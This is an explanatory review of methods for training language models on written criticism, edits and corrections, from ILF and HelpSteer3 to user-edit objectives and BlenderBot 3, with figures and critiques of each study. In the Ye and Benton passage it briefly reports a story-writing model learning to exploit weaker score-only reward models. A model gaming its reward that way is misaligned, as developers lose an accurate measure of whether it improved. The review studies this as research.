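| Revisions based on reviewers' criticism (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

Chen and colleagues report a rise from 22% to 36%, but the 22% is the score of a model that had become worse at solving a task in one attempt after fine-tuning on MBPP's solutions. CodeGen scored 26% before fine-tuning, and an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), reported a ten-point improvement over that score. MBPP's solutions included more programs to which CodeGen assigned very low probability, which may be why it learned little from them. The 3-point lead over reviewers' repairs is small for a test of 100 tasks.

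A ten-point gain from 78 examples is still large. The paper's count of 122 criticisms consists of 44 for training the reviser and 78 for the final data. It leaves out the 50 tasks for which reviewers wrote criticism but every revision failed, so the result actually required 172 criticisms, plus the 44 repairs. The repairs may not be essential. When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 to revise the programs instead, the final model scored 34% and 32%, respectively.

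Outputs are easier to check in summarization and programming than in open conversation. A reader can compare a summary with the post, and a computer can run a program's tests. Advice about a funeral speech has no equivalent test, and the person asking may not have said what worries them. Both tasks also involve short outputs and a single request. ILF's results therefore don't show that it can teach a model when to ask a question or how much detail someone wants. The 2022 paper listed conversational assistance as future work.

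### When the reviser ignores the criticism, or the criticism is wrong

Scheurer and colleagues asked crowd workers how often a revision fixed the most important fault that the reviewer had named, and how it compared with the first summary:

| Revision | Fixes the main fault | Preferred to the first summary |
|---|---|---|
| Written without seeing the criticism | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Written with the criticism | 49.6% | 63.9% |
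| Best of five written with the criticism | 57.4% | 69.1% |

The criticism clearly had an effect, but even the selected revisions failed to address its main point more than 40% of the time. If the training data was similar, thousands of its examples taught the model a fault that a reviewer had pointed out. A good part of the improvement also came from telling the model to write a better summary, with no human input. The selection step was also weak. Its choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, while taking the longest revision won 65% of the time.

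Smaller models rarely revised text correctly. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%. Newer models should do much better, but longer criticism may still be harder to follow. In the code experiment, reviewers' criticisms averaged 69 words and covered 1.8 bugs on average, and the revising model's success rate fell as the number of bugs rose.

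Irrelevant criticism is of little use. Before training CodeGen to revise programs, Chen and colleagues shuffled the criticisms so that each program was paired with comments on a different one. The share of tasks CodeGen repaired within ten attempts fell from 13.8% to 4.0%.

Criticism that is relevant but mistaken is more dangerous, and neither experiment measured its effect on the final model. For code, the researchers removed incorrect criticisms by hand, then discarded every revision that failed the tests. The summaries had no such safeguard. If a reviewer wrongly insists that Apollo 11 landed in 1968, the selection step favours a revision with that year over one that keeps 1969, because it scores revisions on how well they follow the criticism.

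The criticisms that text-davinci-002 wrote hint at the harm that poor criticism can do. In a sample of 50, 14% identified no fault in a program that had failed its tests, including one that read "Great job!", and 8% were unrelated to the program. The model fine-tuned on the resulting revisions did no better than CodeGen. But text-davinci-002 also wrote the revisions, so its poor criticism may not be the only cause.

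### Putting the feedback in the prompt

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, use no reviser. They collect responses from a model, pair each with verbal feedback from another model or from users, and train the model to produce the response given the instruction and the feedback. SteerLM works similarly but uses numbers instead of sentences. After training, a good response can be requested by including in the input the praise it should earn, for instance that the code is correct, efficient and compact. In a second stage, they collect the model's responses to such requests, pair them with new feedback, and train the model on the new pairs.

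Both stages use the SFT loss and keep poor responses in the data, described as poor. Luo and colleagues report that in pilot experiments their method matched or surpassed both GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, and fine-tuning on filtered responses. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* had earlier reported that this kind of conditioning matched a standard reinforcement-learning method on summarisation with 20% of the samples that method used.

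Methods without a reviser avoid the problem of a model ignoring the criticism while rewriting, but wrong feedback still does damage. As in SteerLM 2.0, Bayes' rule implies that the ideal trained model weights each response's original probability by its chance of receiving the requested feedback. Suppose that 10% of the original model's programs work, and that 90% of working programs and 20% of broken ones receive the feedback "correct". When asked for a correct program, the ideal trained model then produces a working one 33% of the time. If only 5% of broken programs received that feedback, the figure would be 67%.

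### Critics and editors that work on every answer

*HelpSteer3* (2025) is closer to conversation, with open-ended requests on general subjects, science and coding, and in several languages. More than 7,000 people in over 80 regions took part. Some wrote feedback on how helpful each response was, and others edited the response to follow the combined feedback. Combining several people's comments gives some protection against one person's mistake.

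The project used this data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits. When a user asks something, an ordinary chat model drafts a response, the feedback model criticises it and the edit model revises it. *HelpSteer3* claims state-of-the-art performance for this system and reports that it improves with more drafts, feedback and edits.

The human comments and edits are natural SFT targets for the two helpers, but the chat model isn't trained on them, so it can repeat a mistake in its next draft and the helpers have to find and fix it again. ILF does the revision once, during training.

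### Comments on single passages

Reviewers can highlight the words they dislike instead of describing where the problem is. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight passages they liked or disliked in 277 long answers about documents such as news articles and restaurant reviews. Annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages, ticked reasons from a list, and could add comments. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right.

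Each step yields a preference pair, with the text before the change as the worse response and the text after it as the better one. Human judges compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Preference training on two ranked samples | 1465 |
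| Preference training on the original and its first edit | 1525 |
| Preference training on the original and its final rewrite | 1612 |
| Preference training on every step | 1634 |

SFT on the rewrites, the variant closest to ILF, brought no improvement. Following it with preference training that contrasted the same rewrites with the originals raised the rating by 235 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 79% of comparisons. This is probably because a rewrite repeats most of the original text. SFT therefore mostly trains the model on words it would have written anyway, while in a preference loss most of the shared text cancels out and the changed passages count for more. ILF's code data also consisted of small repairs, but only on tasks that the model had failed 30 times.

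The gain from using every step instead of only the final rewrite isn't statistically significant. The lead over ordinary ranked samples is barely significant, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. Collecting the comments took only slightly longer than asking annotators to choose the better answer, at 455 seconds per pair against 419. Annotators almost never highlighted exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues interpret this disagreement as a range of legitimate preferences, but it also means that the faults a model learns to avoid depend on who read its answers.

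### Whether words carry more than scores

In their post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, ILF's developers call comparisons low-resolution feedback. In principle they are right, because a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit. Luo and colleagues give the example of a redundant but correct response and a compact one full of typos, which might both score 0.8. This is a good argument against a single overall score, but a weaker one against HelpSteer's older ratings, which already rate correctness and verbosity separately.

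The experiments so far don't separate the effect of written criticism from the effect of rewriting. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators gave both comparisons and comments, and the comments led to the better model. But the comments also came with rewriting, and no model in that study was trained on rewrites made without comments. In Scheurer and colleagues' study, rewriting without criticism produced much of the improvement.

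Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared words and scores more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model, standing in for a human expert. Claude wrote a detailed judgement of each story and then gave it a score. The researchers trained a weaker reward model on these judgements and used it to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Every few hundred steps, Claude judged new stories and the researchers updated the reward model.

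In this design, SFT trains the grader to imitate the expert, rather than training the story writer, which learns by reinforcement. When the grader learned from full written judgements, the method recovered about 80% of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements. Reward models that learned only from the scores were much less robust, and the story writer learned to exploit them sooner. This is the best evidence here that written judgements add something beyond scores, although no person wrote them.

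Human criticism can also reveal when a model's correct judgement rests on bad reasons. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models criticise pairs of responses from HelpSteer3 and choose the better one, then compared their criticisms with the human ones. Flawed criticism accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A model can pick the better response half the time by guessing, so a correct choice is weak evidence that it understood the difference. Reward models chose more accurately when training rewarded them for matching people's main criticisms as well as for choosing correctly. However, another language model judged the matches, and a sound criticism that no reviewer had made could count as flawed.

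## Edited responses from hired editors, customer-service agents and writers

Editors change a response directly, whereas a written criticism leaves the changes to another person or to a model that may ignore the criticism. Meta let reviewers edit responses for Llama 3, and the HelpSteer3 project used people's edits to train a separate editing model. What a model can learn from an edit depends on who made it and why. Hired editors follow guidelines, customer-service agents edit while a customer waits, and people who use a writing assistant edit emails for their own use.

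### What two editors changed in Italian dialogues

In *Fine-tuning with HED-IT*, Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues (2024) built a collection of Italian dialogues with versions from before and after editing. Some of the dialogues are excerpts from film scripts. ChatGPT rewrote other excerpts to make sense out of context, and wrote the remaining dialogues from prompts such as a news agency's tweets. All the dialogues are between two characters, not between a user and an assistant, so the results are better evidence of how natural a model sounds than of whether it helps anyone.

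Two of the paper's authors, both master's students in computational linguistics and native speakers, did the editing. ChatGPT's characters kept agreeing, thanking each other and saying that they understood the other's point of view, even when the prompt asked for strong disagreement. Their conversations also tended to end with the same farewells. The editors cut or reworded these passages. The film excerpts often relied on something visible on screen. In one, a man says he is the husband, and someone tells him that only "interested" people may come in. The editor changed this to people involved in the case and added a last line in which the husband protests.

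How much the editors changed depended on the source:

| | Film excerpts | Excerpts rewritten by ChatGPT | Dialogues written by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 55.9% | 19.1% | 2.2% |
| Edited | 37.3% | 76.1% | 95.4% |
| Left unchanged | 6.8% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Nearly all of ChatGPT's dialogues needed some editing, but few were too flawed to fix. The editors started with 9,301 dialogues and kept 7,197. In a separate test, one person edited 39 dialogues an hour but wrote 17 an hour from scratch.

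Crowdworkers then rated 208 of ChatGPT's dialogues and their edited versions on a scale from 1 to 5. Editing improved the dialogues, mainly by making them sound more human. The average rating for how likely a machine was to have written the text fell from 3.30 to 2.88, while the average for understandability rose from 4.05 to 4.18.

### How much of the improvement reached the models

Occhipinti and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models, once on the original dialogues and once on the same number of edited ones. For the human evaluation, each of the six resulting models continued 100 conversations from their first two turns. Three people answered two questions about each continuation, for a total of 3,600 evaluations from 169 participants.

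Each cell in the table gives the result with the original data, then with the edited data. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

| Measure | 1.4 billion parameters | 6.9 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.0 to 11.6 | 13.1 to 10.5 | 11.7 to 11.0 |
| Perplexity without the last 20% of turns | 13.5 to 11.4 | 10.5 to 8.3 | 10.0 to 8.1 |
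| Most probable word is correct | 58.3% to 57.1% | 61.8% to 60.8% | 62.7% to 61.2% |
| Repetition in generated text | 1.53 to 1.43 | 2.02 to 1.71 | 1.49 to 1.78 |
| Understandable (1 to 5) | 2.99 to 2.98 | 3.43 to 3.38 | 3.45 to 3.49 |
| Probably written by a machine (1 to 5) | 4.24 to 4.14 | 4.04 to 3.89 | 4.08 to 3.93 |

Models trained on the edited data had better perplexity, while those trained on the original data had better word accuracy. Neither comparison is fair, because the researchers tested each model on its own version of the dialogues. A model trained on dialogues with polite farewells, for example, does well at predicting them. When the researchers left out the last 20% or 30% of each dialogue, the gap in word accuracy nearly closed.

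Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that editing matters more for small models, mainly because the gap in perplexity is only 0.7 for the largest. But without the last 20% of turns, the gaps are 2.2, 2.2 and 2.0, so they barely differ by model size. They also cite repetition, but the text of the paper reverses the result for the largest model, whose output became more repetitive when the data was edited.

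The human ratings moved in the hoped-for direction on only one of the two questions. All three models seemed slightly less machine-like after training on edited dialogues, while understandability rose only for the largest. The paper reports no significance test or interval. Each model received 300 ratings per question, so if individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of a difference between two models would be

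$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{300} + \frac{1}{300}} \approx 0.08$$

and a difference would have to reach about 0.16 to pass the usual test. None of the six does. The changes in understandability, at 0.05 or less, could easily be chance. The three falls in machine-likeness are more convincing together than separately, because they all go the same way and average 0.13.

That gain is about a third of the improvement that editing made to the training dialogues themselves. It also includes the effect of deleting dialogues, since 17% of the original training set came from dialogues that the editors deleted. The experiment therefore gives weak evidence of a small gain in naturalness, and doesn't show how much of it came from rewording.

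### Agents who choose from prepared replies

*Deploying a Retrieval based Response Model for Task Oriented Dialogues* (Poddar, Szarvas and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot for Amazon's customer service that selects its replies from a fixed pool instead of generating them. A program picked sentences that human agents had often used and that differed from those already in the pool. Between 500 and 1,000 sentences covered most of what agents needed to say. A reply can also carry conditions and actions. For example, "I have issued a refund to your credit card" triggers the refund, and the system won't offer that reply if the order isn't eligible.

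The model first learned to pick the real next sentence in hundreds of thousands of past conversations. Poddar and colleagues then used it to assist human agents. It suggested one or more replies to each customer message, and the agent could accept one, search the pool for another, or report that the pool contained no suitable reply.

The agent's choice became the correct answer in the training data, and other replies from the pool served as wrong answers. Usually the program picked the wrong answers at random. When the agent had searched, it also used the suggestions that the agent had passed over. The model gives each reply a score $s$, and the loss for one correct reply $s^+$ and several wrong ones $s_j^-$ has the form

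$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s^+) - \sum_j \log\big(1 - \sigma(s_j^-)\big)$$

Suppose a customer can't print a return label. The model suggests asking which item they want to return, a reply it scores at 2. The agent searches for another reply and picks an offer to email a new label, which the model scored at 0. A random sentence about gift cards scores −4. The agent's choice adds 0.69 to the loss, the model's suggestion adds 2.13, and the gift-card sentence adds only 0.02. The model had already given the gift-card sentence a low score, so it learns far more from the mistake that the agent corrected.

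Poddar and colleagues call this supervised fine-tuning, but it lowers the scores of rejected replies directly, which makes it closer to preference training.

Training only on agents' choices made the model worse at following ordinary conversations. The researchers fixed this by mixing in an equal number of examples from the first stage. The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning for two kinds of customer request:

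| Measure | Starting a return | Asking about a return or refund |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reply ranked first, in offline tests | 76% to 80.9% | 71% to 76.4% |
| Agent accepted the top suggestion, live | 71% to 84.9% | 17% to 46.6% |
| Agents could resolve the request with the pool, live | 52% to 56.6% | 39% to 46.3% |

The live acceptance rates are the best evidence that the agents' choices helped. The offline gains are less informative because the second test contained only prepared replies, which are easier to rank than free conversation. The figure in the last row rose because agents had suggested new replies for the pool, not because of model training.

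The large rise for refund questions may also be partly due to how the suggestions were first shown. Agents handling those requests initially saw four at once, and Poddar and colleagues found that they often chose arbitrarily among similar replies. They estimate that this lowered acceptance of the top suggestion by about 15%. Arbitrary choices do not harm the customer, but they cannot be distinguished from considered ones in the training data.

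A ranking model also tends to keep suggesting the same common replies, which can keep agents from seeing and approving other good ones. The researchers made the model sample among high-scoring replies instead of always showing the top one. The typical reply then reached a given number of appearances two to three times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

The chatbot for starting returns then went live without an agent in between. It resolved 48.3% of requests, and a later version that used BERT, a pretrained language model, resolved 55.3%. Human agents limited to the same pool had resolved about 56%. A request counted as resolved only if the same customer didn't come back within 24 hours. This is a better check than a reader's opinion, though it might also count requests from customers who gave up. The refund chatbot wasn't ready to deploy, mainly because the model had no detailed tracking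 information for returned packages.

In a newer system, *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), a customer-service agent sees two generated replies, marks which is better and whether to use it, and adds any knowledge the model lacked. A human expert and a model both review these notes before they are used for training.

### One edited email and three training objectives

People who use a writing assistant edit its drafts because they need the edited text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single edit provides three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately.

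In an invented example, a user asks an assistant for an email to Sam about moving a meeting. The assistant drafts "Dear Sam, I hope you are well. Could we move our meeting to Friday?" The user changes it to "Hi Sam, could we move our meeting to Friday?" and sends it. The developer then has a request $x$, a draft $y$ and an edited email $y'$, and can train on this data in three ways.

The first is to imitate the edited email with the ordinary SFT loss, $-\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, which raises the probability of every word in it, including the ones the assistant wrote.

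The second is to use the DPO loss, with the edited email $y'$ as the better response and the draft $y$ as the worse one. The shared text largely cancels, as with CH-Wang and colleagues' rewritten answers, so training concentrates on "Hi" in place of "Dear" and on the missing pleasantry.

The third is to count the work that the user had to do. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the user replaced one word and deleted five, out of 14 in the draft, so the cost is $6/14$, or 0.43. From many drafts and their costs, the developer trains a cost model $f$ to predict how much editing a draft will need. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model write drafts $\tilde{y}$ with a low predicted cost:

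$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim \pi}\left[\bar{f}(x, \tilde{y}) + \beta \log \frac{\pi(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is a pessimistic version of the cost model. For each draft, it takes the highest prediction among all the cost models that fit the data reasonably well, so that training doesn't favor a draft just because one model underestimates its cost. The second term keeps the language model close to its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as in RLHF.

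The score depends on how many words changed, not on how much the changes mattered. If the draft had named the wrong day, correcting it would have changed one word in 14, for a score of 0.07, much lower than the score for removing a harmless pleasantry.

### When the user fixes only part of the draft

If the user had been in a hurry and changed only "Dear" to "Hi", imitation would train the model to write that it hopes Sam is well, although the user dislikes the phrase. The preference loss would mostly teach the model that "Hi" is better than "Dear", which is still true.

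Misra and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability $\gamma$ of turning it into the best possible response. They write $\pi$ for the distribution of drafts, $q \circ \pi$ for the distribution of edited responses, and $\pi^*$ for the ideal distribution. The distance between two distributions runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Then

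$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^* \rVert \le (1 - \gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi^* \rVert$$

If the drafts are at a distance of 0.8 from the ideal and editing removes a fraction $\gamma$ = 0.9 of that distance, the edited responses are within 0.08 of the ideal. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, they may still be 0.72 away. A model that imitates the edits perfectly copies the edited distribution, so more edits of the same drafts can't close the remaining gap. Edits of the new model's drafts can narrow it further with each round. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, ten rounds would reduce the distance from 0.8 to about 0.28.

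Their guarantee for the preference loss doesn't depend on $\gamma$. It needs the drafts and edits to cover a wide enough range of responses, and it relies on an assumption about users:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal distribution makes one response four times as likely as another, people must be four times as likely to edit the less likely response into the more likely one as to do the reverse. This seems roughly right for someone who knows what they want, but it would fail for a user who keeps "correcting" a true statement to a false one.

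### Tests with simulated users

Misra and colleagues tested the theory on summarising articles and writing emails. Each kind of article had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, simulated the user who edited them. A "strong" user applied every preference, while a "weak" user applied only some each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edits per user for summaries and 10,000 for emails, and trained the drafting model. They then measured how much a strong user still had to edit in 200 new drafts.

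They also tried two ways of combining the methods. Early combination adds the SFT loss to the preference loss while training a single model. Late combination keeps three trained models, one from each loss alone and one from early combination, and learns which to use from the edits that users make. For each new request it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

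where $N$ is the number of drafts that model has written so far, $C$ is their total editing cost, $t$ is the number of the current request and $\alpha$ sets how much to experiment. A model that has had few chances gets a large discount, so the system tries it again before giving up on it.

The table gives the average editing cost, where lower is better:

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
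|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation (SFT) | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early combination | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late combination | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitation helped a lot with summaries when the user had made every change, but hardly at all when the user had made only some, as the theorem predicts. For emails, imitation's results with the two users were close, and DPO did better with both, so the support for the theorem comes mainly from summaries. DPO produced worse summaries than no training when it learned from the strong user.

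Early combination was far better than either loss alone for summaries, but no better than DPO for emails. Late combination didn't have the lowest cost in any column. It was never far behind the best method, but its largest gap, 0.159, was only negligibly smaller than early combination's 0.161. The overall pattern was much the same when a different model simulated the user in the tests.

The models trained with DPO or early combination tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring. The researchers didn't train a model on the cost objective because it was too hard to implement, although late combination uses costs to choose between models.

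The larger limitation is that a simulated user made all the edits. It works from a fixed written list of preferences, so its edits don't reflect fatigue or changes of mind, as a person's might. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

### Edits that contain what the model couldn't know

Real users also know things that the assistant doesn't. If the person writing to Sam adds "I have a dentist's appointment on Thursday", training the model to imitate that sentence may teach it to invent appointments, just as a demonstration about a town hall it doesn't know may teach it to invent architects.

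Clinicians who edit a model's drafts often add information that the model's input doesn't support, such as a recent laboratory result. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 medical notes that a commercial system drafted from recorded visits and clinicians then edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain such information.

They couldn't publish those notes, so they tested training on a partly artificial dataset instead. Three small models drafted summaries of real hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match clinicians' summaries. After SFT on the edited versions, the models covered more of what clinicians had considered important. But their accuracy, scored from 1 to 5 against the patient's earlier notes, fell from 2.3 to 2.1 for one model, 3.4 to 1.9 for another and 2.9 to 2.0 for the third.

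Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 split each edit into individual changes, check them against the notes and undo any the notes did not support. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement and stayed about as faithful to the notes as they were before training. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays. They judged the untrained model more faithful than the model trained on all edits in eight cases, but no more faithful than the model trained on filtered edits in nine.

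The filter makes mistakes. Its decisions about what the notes supported matched clinicians' judgements 78% of the time for one model's drafts. Some facts may also have looked unsupported only because the hospital's records were incomplete.

Removing unsupported claims can also remove information the reader needs. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a similar attempt with customer-service replies, where only 74.8% of the operators' factual claims were fully supported when checked. The researchers had the replies rewritten without the unsupported claims and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies. Its answers matched the intended response 55.2% of the time, significantly less often than those of the baseline model, GPT-5.5. The researchers suggest that some of the deleted claims had been essential to solving the customer's problem.

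### What it means when nobody edits

An unedited draft has a different effect under each of the three objectives. In imitation, it serves as a perfect example. In the preference loss, the better and worse responses are identical, so they cancel and the model learns nothing from the draft. In the cost objective, the draft has a cost of zero, the best possible score.

How to interpret unedited text depends on why the person left it alone, and so on what they had at stake. Occhipinti and colleagues' editors were there to find faults, and they left only 4.5% of the dialogues unchanged. An unchanged dialogue had therefore passed a close reading, but its editor had no personal need for it and knew nothing about the speakers beyond the text.

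A customer-service agent who accepts a suggested reply knows the customer's problem and must deal with the consequences if the reply is wrong. But the customer is waiting, and looking for a better reply takes time, so acceptance may mean only that the suggestion was good enough.

Someone writing their own email knows best what to say, but has no reason to improve it beyond what the occasion requires. They may leave a draft unedited because it is exactly right, because the email isn't important, or because they missed a mistake. They may also have given up on the draft and written the email elsewhere, in which case the model would be trained to imitate a draft the user rejected. A developer could rule out that last case by recording whether the user sent the draft.

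## Chatbots that ask users for corrections, from the self-feeding chatbot to BlenderBot 3

Developers can only guess why a user left a draft unedited unless the chatbot asks. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot that asked what it should have said whenever the other person seemed dissatisfied, then trained it on the answers. Researchers at the same company, Facebook (now Meta), later compared several kinds of feedback and released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that asked the public for corrections.

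### When the self-feeding chatbot asks

The chatbot made small talk with paid reviewers. It didn't write its own replies, but picked them from 127,712 messages in PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between strangers hired to get to know each other. It trained on three tasks:

| Task | What the model reads | What it learns to predict | Source of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The latest messages | The next message a person wrote | PersonaChat, and the chatbot's own conversations when they go well |
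| Satisfaction | The latest messages, including the partner's reaction | Whether the partner is satisfied | 1,000 examples that partners rated |
| Feedback | The messages before a bad reply | The partner's answer when asked for a correction | The chatbot's conversations when they go badly |

After each message from its partner, the self-feeding chatbot estimates the partner's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate is above 0.5, the chatbot replies as usual, and the program saves the partner's message as an example of what a person would say at that point. If it is below 0.5, the chatbot writes, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The program saves the answer, and the chatbot asks for a new topic. The researchers periodically retrain the chatbot on everything it has collected.

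One partner asked the chatbot whether it preferred the beach or the woods for a picnic, and it replied that it was seeing a doctor about its knees. When the chatbot asked for a correction, the partner wrote that it could have chosen the beach or the woods, which would not work as a reply to the original question. In a sample of 200 corrections, only 53% could be used word for word as replies. The rest suggested a reply, gave an instruction or listed several options.

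Hancock and colleagues didn't clean up these answers. For a conversation $x$, the model gives every candidate message $y'$ a score $s(x, y')$, and the loss for the correct message $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(x,y')}}$$

which has the form of the SFT loss for one token, with whole messages in place of tokens. The feedback task uses the same loss and the same parameters, with the partner's answer in place of $y$ and a marker that identifies it as feedback. Learning to expect an answer about beaches and woods should therefore also make replies about beaches and woods score higher.

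The method depends on the chatbot noticing its mistakes. The model's uncertainty about its own reply was a poor sign of a mistake, partly because several replies can be equally good, and the partner's reaction was a much better one. With 1,000 rated examples, the satisfaction model caught 84% of the failures in a test, and 84% of the replies it flagged were failures, so about one apology in six would have been unnecessary.

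### How the gains shrank with more original data

To test the chatbot, the researchers had it pick the reply a person had actually given from 20 candidates. The columns show how many PersonaChat examples it started with:

| Added examples | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 131,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied partners | 35.4% | 37.9% | 40.2% | 45.0% |
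| 60,000 answers to the request for a correction | 37.8% | 40.6% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 42.0% | 43.3% | 46.3% |

The gain from using both falls from 9.4 points to 1.6. Starting from 20,000 PersonaChat examples, the chatbot needed 120,000 new examples to do about as well as it would have with 40,000 more from PersonaChat. The new examples were much cheaper to collect because nobody had to organise a conversation between two people.

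On average, 20,000 answers helped about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages, probably because each answer addressed a mistake the model had made. Answers given to the retrained model helped slightly more than answers given to an older version.

Training the chatbot on its own replies failed. Even when the researchers kept only replies that seemed to have satisfied the partner, accuracy in the first column fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Partners may not complain about a reply that is merely tolerable. The researchers also tried to train a classifier to recognise excellent replies, but even when it had to find only a tenth of them, at most 70% of the replies it picked were excellent.

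A chatbot can learn small talk by imitating its partner because both sides say the same kinds of things. An assistant's users mostly write requests, so a model that imitated them might answer a question with another question, as GPT-3 did. Hancock and colleagues leave open whether such requests would help train an assistant, but they expect the corrections to remain usable.

### Which kind of feedback helped most

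In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) studied tasks rather than small talk. They asked 152 reviewers what they would want from a chatbot that could search the internet, and collected 1,108 tasks with descriptions of what would count as success. One person who needed gravel for a driveway wanted the chatbot to ask about the driveway's length, where they lived and their price range before showing any gravel.

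Reviewers then held more than 14,000 conversations with chatbots about these tasks. The resulting dataset, FITS, has over 210,000 messages. Reviewers marked each chatbot reply as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they described the fault and picked what had failed from a menu. Depending on that choice, they then wrote a better search query, marked the relevant part of the search results, or wrote a better reply. The conversation continued from the correction, so one mistake didn't ruin the rest of it.

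The researchers used this feedback to train two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Some methods used ordinary fine-tuning on text that reviewers had supplied. For written feedback, the researchers trained the model to predict the comment, as in the self-feeding chatbot. Other methods used only the yes-or-no ratings. A reward model trained on the ratings could rerank candidate replies during a conversation, as LaMDA's scorer did, or select replies for fine-tuning, a method called rejection sampling.

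A method called DIRECTOR also used the ratings to steer the model away from bad replies. It gives the model a second output, which estimates how likely each possible next token is to belong in a good reply. Suppose the ordinary output gives "sports" a probability of 0.6 and "music" 0.3, but the second output rates them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 for "sports" and 0.27 for "music", so "music" becomes the more likely choice. Bad replies train only the second output, so the model never learns to imitate them.

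New conversations with reviewers gave these results, with the average final rating out of 5 in brackets:

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2: good replies | SeeKeR: good replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% (3.09) | 49.3% (3.52) |
| Ratings, reranking | 36.1% (3.00) | 53.7% (3.55) |
| Ratings, fine-tuning on the top candidate | 36.4% (2.83) | not tested |
| Written feedback, fine-tuning | 37.0% (3.22) | 51.3% (3.55) |
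| Ratings, DIRECTOR | 37.8% (3.07) | 55.5% (3.48) |
| Corrected replies, fine-tuning | 40.3% (3.37) | 52.2% (3.47) |
| Corrections to the step that failed, fine-tuning | 42.0% (3.35) | 56.7% (3.64) |
| Corrections to the step that failed and ratings, DIRECTOR | 47.0% (3.38) | 59.1% (3.73) |

Corrections to the failed step were the most useful single form of feedback for both BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, and adding DIRECTOR helped further. The ranking of the other methods is less certain, because corrected replies beat DIRECTOR with ratings alone for BlenderBot 2 but did worse than it for SeeKeR. All three methods that used only ratings also slightly lowered BlenderBot 2's final rating, although the share of good replies rose.

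A person who asks which gravel to buy usually can't write the correct answer, but can often see that the chatbot searched for the wrong thing. This may be one reason correcting the faulty step worked so well. Written feedback might have done better with a more direct method than predicting the complaint, such as ILF, in which a model uses the feedback to revise the reply.

### What BlenderBot 3's users objected to

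*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Its fine-tuning data included the corrections in FITS. Users could give any message a thumbs up or down. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons, after which the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The self-feeding chatbot had guessed when users were dissatisfied, whereas BlenderBot 3 relied on their clicks. This avoided unnecessary apologies but missed dissatisfied users who didn't click.

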